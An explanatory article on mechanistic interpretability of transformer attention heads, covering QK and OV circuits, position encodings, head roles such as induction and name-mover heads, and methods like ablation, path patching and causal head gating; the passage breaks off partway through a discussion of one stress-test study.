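# Reading and certifying attention-head roles from model weights alone

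## What an attention head computes and what a role is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, scores each token that might come next. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, have given many heads a role, which is a short description such as "looks at the previous token" or "copies names". They find these roles mostly by running the model on text and recording what the heads do. But a head is just a few matrices of numbers that stop changing when training ends, so in principle one could look for its role in those numbers. How well that can work depends first on what a head computes.

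### The head formula

Each token starts as a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. The vectors of an $n$-token text, stacked as rows, form an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, whose rows are the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embeddings and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each row into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. Layers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), but these work on each position separately.

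One head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, have shape $d \times d_h$ and map a row of the stream down to a much shorter vector: a query, a key and a value. The fourth, $W_O$, has shape $d_h \times d$ and maps back up. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, scores how strongly $i$ attends to $j$. A mask $M$ sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into non-negative weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and passes the result through $W_O$:

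$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(X) = A\,X\,W_V W_O .$$

In this formula $W_Q$ occurs only next to $W_K^\top$, and $W_V$ only next to $W_O$, so the four matrices act through two products, the QK matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to them. Two heads with different query and key weights but the same products compute the same function, so individual entries of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ carry little meaning (the symmetries behind this come later). Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so their matrices are the transposes of these. They also point out that concatenating the outputs of all heads and multiplying once by a large output matrix, as attention layers are usually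 described, is equivalent to summing the outputs of separate heads, so we can study one head at a time.

The formula leaves out bias terms and layer normalisation, a step that rescales each row before the head uses it. One can fold the biases into the weights exactly, but can fold in layer normalisation only up to a scale factor. That factor depends on the input, so it can't be determined from the weights alone.

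GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in total, with $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$. A head's QK and OV matrices are each 768 by 768, with nearly 590,000 entries, but each factors through 64 dimensions and so has rank at most 64. At least 704 of the 768 independent directions in the stream therefore do not affect what a given head copies. Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

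### How position enters

Apart from the mask, the formula does not depend on word order, so swapping two earlier tokens leaves the head's output at a later position unchanged. Models therefore need some way to represent position, and three are in common use.

GPT-2 learns a vector $p_i$ for each position and adds it to the embedding $e_i$ of the token there. In the first layer, the score (before scaling) is $(e_i + p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j + p_j)^\top$, which expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The QK matrix acts on position information in the same way as on any other content in the stream. A head can attend to the previous token by making $p_i W_{QK}\, p_{i-1}^\top$ large for every $i$.

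A second method keeps position out of the stream. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts $m(i-j)$ from each score. The slope $m$ is fixed before training and differs from head to head, running from $1/2$ down to $1/256$ in a model with eight heads. In the steepest head, ALiBi subtracts 5 from the score of a token ten places back, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 150. In the shallowest head, the same distance cuts the weight by about 4 per cent. Because this penalty supplies positional information, the QK matrix need not carry any positional structure.

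Rotary position encoding (RoPE) comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, some pairs fast and some slowly. In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel, and only the distance $\Delta = i - j$ survives. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the resulting score into a fixed part and a part that varies with distance, which in row-vector form reads

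$$x_i W_Q R(\Delta) W_K^\top x_j^\top = x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top + x_i W_Q\,[R(\Delta) - I]\,W_K^\top x_j^\top ,$$

where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation and $I$ the identity matrix. At distance zero the second term vanishes. So in a RoPE model the QK matrix alone gives the score a token would have with itself, and anyone who wants to know where the head looks needs a whole family of matrices, one per distance. This is the normal case today: Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call RoPE a core component of modern transformers.

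The same behaviour can look different in the weights depending on the position scheme. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) examined the heads that attend most strongly to the previous token in each of seven models. The QK matrices of these heads behaved more like rotations than those of most other heads in the three RoPE models, and less like rotations than most in the three models with learned positions and the one with ALiBi. Seven models is a small sample, with only one for ALiBi, but the split was clean and the algebra gives a reason to expect it. A weight test for previous-token heads may well fail on Llama if it was tuned on GPT-2.

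Unlike the textbook head, a head in many language models shares some of its weights with other heads. A model that generates text must reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, which is slow. To reduce this work, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention, in which several heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. *HydraHead*, a 2026 paper on mixing attention types, reports that modern language models mostly use this design. The heads of a group have the same $W_K$ and $W_V$ but different $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so their QK matrices differ but share a factor, as do their OV matrices. They also copy from the same 64 or 128 directions of the stream. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, found that grouped heads in the Llama-3.1 models often carry out the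 same or similar operations, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent evidence.

### The role vocabulary

Most of the standard role names appear in one paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" in 99.3 per cent of such cases, and the paper traces this behaviour to 26 heads.

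A *duplicate-token head* attends from a token to an earlier copy of itself, here from the second "John" to the first, and writes information about that copy's position. A *previous-token head* attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it to the current position. An *induction head* continues repeated patterns. A *name-mover head* attends from the end of the sentence to an earlier name and raises that name's logit. Other heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead.

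Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attended to names and lowered their logits, which in this task worked against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explained why a model would have such heads. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it already occurs in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. A *suppression head* is a head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to.

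"Previous-token head" describes only where a head attends, not what it copies, while "name mover" and "suppression head" describe both where a head attends and what it writes. So evidence from the OV matrix, however good, cannot establish whether a head is a previous-token head.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) formally defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition because analysing weights gets much more complicated in large models with MLPs. A claim to have found induction heads in the weights is therefore a prediction about what those heads will do when the model runs.

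### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose the text contains A B, and later A again. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat". The model should now predict B. One layer of attention cannot find B by matching it with the second A because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the two have no information in common at the start. Matching them takes two heads in different layers.

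Write $a$ and $b$ for the stream vectors of the two tokens, and leave position and scaling aside. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends to A and writes what it finds there. The row at B changes from $b$ to $b + a W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}$, so that B now carries a mark of what came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A forms its query from $a$ and compares it with the key at B:

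$$a\,W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}}\,\big(b + a\,W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\big)^{\top} = a\,W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}}\,b^\top + a\,W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}}\,\big(W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\big)^{\top} a^\top .$$

The last term has the same token at both ends. If the product of matrices in the middle gives high scores to matching tokens, the induction head attends to B because A came before it. It then copies B through its own OV matrix, which raises B's logit. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that were never adjacent in training.

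Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, since the first head's output enters the second head's keys. The "previous occurrence" part of the role comes from the two heads together. Someone who inspected only the induction head's QK matrix would see that it matches content and might mistake the head for a duplicate-token head.

### Capacity, use and causal contribution

Calling head 10.7 a suppression head may mean that its weights allow it to suppress the tokens it attends to (a claim about capacity), that it does so on some range of texts (use), or that the model's output would change if the head were removed (causal contribution). Writers often move from one claim to another, but each needs different evidence.

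For head 10.7 the first two agree well. McDougall and colleagues computed from the weights what would happen if the head attended to each token of the vocabulary in turn. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On web text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24 per cent of the time. The agreement need not hold for other heads. Elhelo and Geva scored the heads of Llama-3.1 8B for 19 operations, once from weights and once from outputs. For mapping a word to its last letter, the two scores correlated at 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, and at 0.36 when it attended freely in context. The scores from weights were the same in both comparisons, so the lower correlation reflects a change in what the heads did in context.

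A head's causal contribution can differ even more sharply from its use. Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once by replacing their outputs with averages, and expected the model to fail. Its preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the job, and head 10.7 switched from working against the right answer to working slightly for it. The name movers do move names, even though removing them has little effect on this test. An ablation result therefore depends on both the head and everything that can take over its job. The same study found induction heads whose output marked the position of the repeated name instead of promoting the next token, so a familiar mechanism can serve a different function than usual.

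A head's weights bear most directly on what it can do. Bento proposes a positional score and describes it as a measure of capacity, not usage, since a head that could respond to position may ignore it on a given input. Weights give much stronger evidence about what a head cannot do, because if they rule out a behavior, no input can produce it.

### Reading, certifying, and why an auditor would care

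*Reading* a role means inferring it from the weights without running the model. A reading is an estimate, so it needs checking against behaviour and against the scores of heads with random weights. *Certifying* a property of a head means proving that it holds for every input in a stated set. Bento gives a small example. If the position-dependent part of a RoPE head's score is zero at a chosen set of distances, then for any two stream vectors the score is the same at all of those distances. The proof is short, but it covers only the chosen distances, and it takes the two vectors as given although earlier heads may have written positional information into them. A trained head is also unlikely to reach exactly zero, so a usable certificate would have to bound a small effect instead of excluding it.

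An auditor, meaning someone who must judge a model they may not have built, has practical reasons to want labels that need no test inputs. Elhelo and Geva point out that heads can behave differently on different inputs, so any test set may miss a function the head has. Covering everything could mean running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible if the developer does not release the data. They also note that the examples that activate a head most can suggest a wrong account of it. McDougall and colleagues argue that knowing a mechanism can help predict behaviour on unusual or adversarial text, where past behaviour is a poor guide. From the weights, the auditor would first get a list of capacities, and would need further evidence to learn which of them the model uses or needs.

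## How roles are assigned by running the model

The simplest way to assign a role to a head is to run the model on text where a head with that role should attend to a known position, and check whether it does. In ordinary prose, the word after an earlier "New" is often "York", so a head that attends to "York" may be continuing a repeated pattern or only responding to place names. Researchers therefore use a repeated sequence of random tokens, which has a pattern to continue but no grammar or meaning to respond to.

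### Attention-pattern scores

Wang and colleagues drew 100 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated the sequence once, and computed two scores for each head from its attention matrix. The previous-token score is the average attention from each position to the one just before it. The induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence, 99 positions back.

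A sequence of three tokens, repeated once, is short enough to work through by hand. Each row below gives an invented head's attention from one position to itself and to earlier positions.

| | 1: a | 2: b | 3: c | 4: a | 5: b | 6: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: a** | 1.0 | | | | | |
| **2: b** | 0.9 | 0.1 | | | | |
| **3: c** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | | |
| **4: a** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
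| **5: b** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | |
| **6: c** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The previous-token score is the average of the entries just left of the diagonal in rows 2 to 6. These are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the score is 0.28. Most of that comes from row 2, where the previous token is also the first token of the text, which often receives attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere. In a 200-token sequence, one such row would barely change the average. For the induction score, the second "a" should attend to position 2, the second "b" to position 3 and the second "c" to position 4. Those entries are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7, so the head looks like an induction head.

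A score of 0.7 is more impressive on a long text than on a short one. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.21 on this short sequence, but only about 0.007 on 200 tokens. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) corrected for this by dividing the average attention on the expected tokens by the average attention on all tokens, so that even attention always gives 1. (If we count only the tokens that each position can see, the invented head gets about 3.5.) They studied BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, and criticised earlier work for using a different rule for nearly every role. One study, for instance, called a head local if its strongest attention fell on a neighbouring token 90 per cent of the time, but called it syntactic if it beat a simple baseline by 10 per cent.

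Researchers still have to choose a threshold. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), averaged the induction score over five random sequences and found that about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher, with some reaching 0.98. They left out the copying half of the usual definition, reasoning that a high attention score already identifies induction heads. Papers also use the same name for different scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines the "induction score" as the attention paid to the previous occurrence of the current token itself, which most other papers would treat as the sign of a duplicate-token head. By that measure, the head in the table scores 0.03 instead of 0.7.

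An attention score is evidence of what a head does on the kind of text used to measure it. A high score shows that the head can produce the pattern, while a low score may only mean that the text never called for it. Neither shows whether the model needs the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training small language models on natural text alone or on natural text mixed with short random spans followed by their own copies. They then removed the 2 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and measured accuracy on 19 small tasks that the models had to learn from examples in the prompt. At 0.13 billion parameters, both kinds of model had heads with scores near the maximum, but accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent in the model trained on natural text alone and by only 4.9 per cent in the one also trained on copied spans. The small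 models gave noisy results (removing random heads from the natural-text model *raised* its accuracy by 17 per cent), so the exact figures deserve little weight. But at all three sizes tested, the models trained on natural text alone lost the most accuracy.

### Ablation and patching

To test whether a model needs a head, researchers replace the head's output and measure how much worse the model performs. Replacing it with zeros also removes the head's average output, which later layers may rely on as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". One name occurs twice in every original sentence, so averaging over those would have preserved that information.

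Ablation measures everything that follows from losing a head. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know which heads act on which, and for this they introduced path patching, which changes one head's output along one route only:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original again with one head's output swapped for its value on the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can reach the chosen receiver only directly or through MLPs. Record what the receiver gets.
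3. Run the original once more, giving the receiver that recorded input and letting everything after it respond. The change in the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" measures the importance of the route.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the logits as receiver, they found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 pushed most strongly towards the right name. On average these heads put 0.59 of their attention on that name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (the correlation was above 0.81). Wang and colleagues therefore called them "name movers". With the name movers' queries as receiver, they then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from both Johns. They called these S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence.

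These four heads could be passing on either which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues fed in outputs from sentences where one or both signals pointed the wrong way. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is $+1$ for the original signal and $-1$ for an inverted one. Position therefore counted for more than twice as much as the name. One further step back led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and behind the induction heads to 2.2 and 4.11. On the repeated random tokens, those two had the highest previous-token scores in the model.

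Each label in this circuit rests on two kinds of evidence. Patching showed that the head contributes causally to the task. Most of the names came from attention patterns, which are evidence of how the head is used.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by ablating everything outside its 26 heads. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. It should also respond like the full model when the same heads are removed from both, but it did worse on this test. A search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, a large gap given that the intact model's logit difference is 3.56. Something outside the circuit must therefore also affect the answer.

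### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found eight of the 26 heads, the backup name movers, only by removing the three name movers and picking out the eight unlabeled heads that then affected the answer most. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favored the wrong name, and one followed the second "John". The label "backup name mover" therefore describes what a head does once the name movers are removed, and observing only the intact model would have given little reason to choose it.

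In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard backup heads are to detect. When they ranked GPT-2's heads by the damage caused by removing each one alone, a backup ranked above a non-backup 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. When they first removed the three name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effect had grown, the figure rose to 94 per cent. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40 per cent, so the method depends on removing the right heads. They also prove that a backup which is completely inactive in the intact model can be indistinguishable from a useless head in any measurement made on single heads in that model. Their method avoids this problem, but it requires knowing in advance which primary heads to remove.

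It is less clear that backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are at work all along, pushing against the heads they seem to replace. Their method compares a component's activation on two matched prompts with opposite answers. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ the second minus the first. Setting the component to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

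$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $+1$ is the intact model, $0$ removes the difference between the prompts, and $-1$ swaps one prompt's activation for the other's. Suppose the activations are 3 and 1. Then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$, and setting the component to zero gives a dose of $-2$. What looked like a removal has overshot a complete reversal of the signal. Averages land near zero overall but can miss badly on individual pairs.

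Ahmad and colleagues found that backups' contributions change in a straight line as the dose falls. If backups switched on only in response to a loss, their contributions would stay flat and then jump. The tests mostly covered neurons and other small components in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false, and 68 of the 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted a line, and all seven helped the right answer less as the name movers' signal grew stronger. This agrees with the attention patterns that McDougall and colleagues saw. When the name movers predict a name, suppression heads attend to it more and lower its score, while backup heads attend to it less and so raise its score less. Removing the name movers weakens both effects. Ten heads on one task is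 a small sample, and three of them didn't fit a line, but most backups are probably better described as always responding to the name movers than as spare parts that switch on when needed.

Compensation of this kind also occurs on ordinary text, not only in sentences about Mary and John. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of such text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the logits with what the model lost when they replaced that head's output. For many heads in later layers, the loss was smaller than the direct contribution, though the repair was imperfect. An effect can also be spread too thinly for any single ablation to show it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) screened heads one at a time and traced part of the early layers' effect to about six hundred contributions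 of a few thousandths each, which no list of named heads would capture.

Ablation gives evidence of a head's causal contribution to one task, under one choice of replacement for the head's output. A large drop in performance is good evidence that the model relies on the head, but a small drop is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### Causal Head Gating

Since heads interact, one might adjust all of them together instead of removing them one at a time. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate $G$ between 0 and 1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only the gates, using ordinary next-token prediction on a dataset that represents some task. Training should keep a head's gate open if the head helps and close it if the head does harm.

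That leaves the heads that make no difference. Nothing pushes their gates either way, so an open gate could mean that the head is essential or that training never had a reason to touch it. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues add a weak pressure to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \sigma^{-1}(G),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that should follow, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is an increasing function of the gate, clipped so that the pressure stays small. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the dose above.) They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$ to get a common starting point. From there they fit them twice more, once with $\lambda > 0$, which nudges every gate open and gives $G^+$, and once with $\lambda < 0$, which nudges every gate shut and gives $G^-$. A head that helps resists the push to close, a harmful one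 resists the push to open, and a head that makes no difference goes wherever the pressure sends it. Three invented heads show how the scores come out:

| $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.93** |

Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and checked the scores by ablation. Ablating the facilitating heads one after another made the right answers less likely, ablating the irrelevant heads changed almost nothing, and ablating the interfering heads made the right answers more likely. The mix of roles depended on the task. At a cut-off of 0.5, about a quarter of heads were facilitating and nearly two thirds were irrelevant for questions about syntax, while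 more than half were facilitating for mathematics.

A head can also change category from one fit to the next. Nam and colleagues repeated every fit ten times from different random starts. For syntax in the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5 per cent of heads counted as facilitating in at least one fit, but only 1.4 per cent did in all ten. The researchers conclude that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's importance therefore depends on which others are active. This would be consistent with what ablation showed about backup heads, although some of the variation may be noise in the fitting.

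A variant of the method trains the gates to keep one version of a task and lose another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate learning a task from examples and following a written instruction. They fitted gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, forming plurals. Gates trained to keep the examples version reduced accuracy only from 98 to 92 per cent when the prompt gave examples, but from 98 to 0 when it gave an instruction. Gates trained to keep the instruction version separated the two less cleanly. Accuracy with examples fell to 0 as intended, but accuracy with instructions also dropped, to 21 per cent.

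All of this is evidence about causal contribution, and it accounts for the rest of the model better than single ablations do. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't identify roles such as "previous-token head", because the gates show that a head matters but not what it computes. The label "facilitating" always refers to a head's effect on the dataset used.

### Dictionaries, pictures and heads with several functions

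With all of these methods, a researcher picks a pattern or task in advance and will miss whatever the head does elsewhere. One remedy is to collect attention patterns in bulk and see which ones recur. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treat each attention matrix as a picture. They took 72 million of them from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, and trained an image model to fill in hidden patches. The image model's internal summaries can then be used to cluster similar patterns without anyone naming a role first. The researchers could also predict from the patterns alone whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java correctly, with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy depending on the task. Switching off heads selected on this basis improved its completions by up to 13.6 per cent, but switching off too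 many made performance collapse. The clusters are evidence of use and the effects of switching heads off are evidence of causal contribution, but attention patterns don't show what a head copies.

Dictionary methods fill that gap. A dictionary is a long, learned list of directions in the residual stream, called features, chosen so that a few of them add up to roughly the stream vector at any position. Researchers name a feature after the texts in which it is active, for example "the current token is a newline". If $x_i \approx \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a$, where $d_a$ is a feature's direction and $f_a(i)$ its strength at position $i$, then the attention score splits into pairs of features:

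$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a W_{QK}\, d_b^\top .$$

The largest terms indicate *why* the head attends from $i$ to $j$, and a similar sum for the OV matrix indicates what it writes.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) combine such sums with a viewer that shows a head's attention over a broad sample of text. They built it at Anthropic and tried it on the company's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, one head did induction on rhymes, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An induction score would miss this because it counts only exact repeats, and "gleam" had not occurred before. The sums showed that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a newline after an "ee" sound, after which the head promoted a newline.

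Earlier work had found that another head helps the model keep track of line width by attending from each newline to the one before. On general text, Luger and colleagues saw it do two more things. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also links the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret". To check whether these were all one behaviour applied to tokens that the head processes similarly, they took the head's queries, keys and outputs at its strongest links and plotted them along the directions in which they vary most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses and not as a test, but the plots and attention patterns together are good evidence that this head has at least three unrelated functions.

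A single label for this head would be wrong even if every experiment behind it were right. Someone who studied line breaks would find that the head attends to newlines, and might well find that ablating it harms line breaking. The label "line-width head" would fit both results, but readers couldn't tell from it that removing the head could also affect how the model reads dates. One head can have several roles because it writes to many independent directions at once, which lets later layers separate its outputs. Even the three-part description is incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature sums had suggested.

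A label can also be too narrow. Earlier work on Haiku described one head as picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, whether that is an answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. The plots for this head showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, though they say they lack a description precise enough to test.

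They got further with a third head by writing their own sentences. In 98 per cent of 185 sentences of the form "these five cities are all in this country", with one foreign city slipped in, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. On real text, many of the head's strongest links didn't fit this apparent role. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", where an earlier head had written Zambian features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head attends to foreign places. The tokens alone could not have shown this, because the head was responding to what the earlier head had put there.

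Most of this is evidence of how the heads are used, and it covers a much wider range of text than a repeated random sequence does. The feature sums partly explain the mechanism, but Luger and colleagues did not ablate these heads, so their case studies don't show how much the model depends on each behaviour. They suggest a stronger test for the line-width head, which is to find weights for three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether the three together reproduce the original head's output.

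## Checking a role label when there is no answer key

Nobody assigned roles to the heads of GPT-2 or Llama; researchers described their roles only after training. So when someone reads "induction head" off a head's weights, there is no true list of roles to check the answer against. The usual substitute is a behavioural score, which can also be wrong. If the two disagree, the reading may be wrong, the test text may never have called for the behaviour, or the head's score may be close to the threshold for the label. Even a perfect reading of the weights would not fully agree with labels that contain mistakes, and the size of the gap depends on how much the behavioural labels change when the head stays the same.

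### How far behavioural labels move

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* labels all 1,088 heads of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by where the heads attend while the models copy from a sequence of random words. For each head, it averages the attention from the final position to the previous token, to the first token of the text, and to the earlier occurrence of the current token. It then divides each average by its threshold (0.20, 0.30 and 0.15 respectively). A head gets the label that matches its highest ratio if that ratio exceeds 1 and is at least 1.5 times the second highest. Most of the remaining heads are labeled "diffuse".

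Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the previous token, 0.15 on the first token and 0.06 on the earlier occurrence. These are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4 times their respective thresholds, so the head is labeled a previous-token head. Doubling the thresholds raises the previous-token threshold to 0.40, which is above the head's 0.30, so the same head is labeled diffuse.

When the researchers drew fresh random words from the same pool, 77 to 87 per cent of labels stayed the same. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7 to 35 per cent of labels. Some of the agreement between draws is expected by chance, because a few labels cover most heads. In the largest model, 67 per cent of heads attend mainly to the first token and 27 per cent are diffuse, so two sets of labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on about 52 per cent of heads. The draws were also very alike, and labels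 from more different texts, such as computer code and poetry, might agree much less.

A high overall agreement rate can also hide a large disagreement about a rare role. This study's "induction" label follows the duplicate-token pattern, and switching to the usual definition left 86.9 per cent of labels unchanged. But only 27 heads are labelled as induction heads under the study's definition, while 100 pass the threshold under the usual one.

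Claims about groups of heads were more robust. First-token heads played little part in the shared core of the copying circuits in all 25 combinations of model and threshold tested. So a claim about what previous-token heads tend to do can be correct even if the label on an individual head, such as 5.3, is wrong.

### Induction scores and causal need

A stable label may still be weak evidence about whether the model needs the head. Sabry and Belz compared models trained on natural text with models whose training text also included copied spans, and their results show how much the answer depends on the control. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on their 19 small tasks after they removed either the top induction heads or the same number of random heads.

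| Parameters | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | natural only | −22.6 | +17.0 | −39.6 |
| | with copied spans | −4.9 | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| 0.5 billion | natural only | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| | with copied spans | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.1 |
| 1 billion | natural only | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| | with copied spans | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |

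Sabry and Belz conclude that the model relies more on induction heads produced by natural text. The last column, which subtracts the effect of removing random heads, supports this conclusion at two model sizes but reverses the order at 0.5 billion parameters, so the conclusion is less secure than it appears from the raw drops.

Induction scores were a poor guide to how much a model depended on its top-scoring heads. The highest scores were close to 1 in the two smaller sizes but well below 0.5 at 1 billion parameters. Yet removing the top heads from the natural-text model harmed performance about as much at 1 billion parameters as at the smaller sizes. Sabry and Belz suggest that a wider model may spread copying over more heads, which would lower each head's score without making the heads less useful as a group.

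### Quirke's stress test

Ablation also leaves open what a head contributes. Many papers therefore add other evidence, and Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks how much the usual combination proves. The study separates four findings:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets.
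- **Same-prompt repair:** after removing the head, putting its original output back undoes the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output from a prompt that asks for addition into one that asks for subtraction pushes the model towards adding.

Only the last tests whether the head carries the requested computation in a form that works in a new context.

Quirke used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, all trained to follow instructions. There were five families of 25 prompts each (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times), plus factual questions as a control. To find candidate heads, Quirke set each head's output to zero and scored the head by the damage to the target family minus the largest damage to any other family. The five highest-scoring heads formed a set. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family,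 removing the set mainly hurt the target family.

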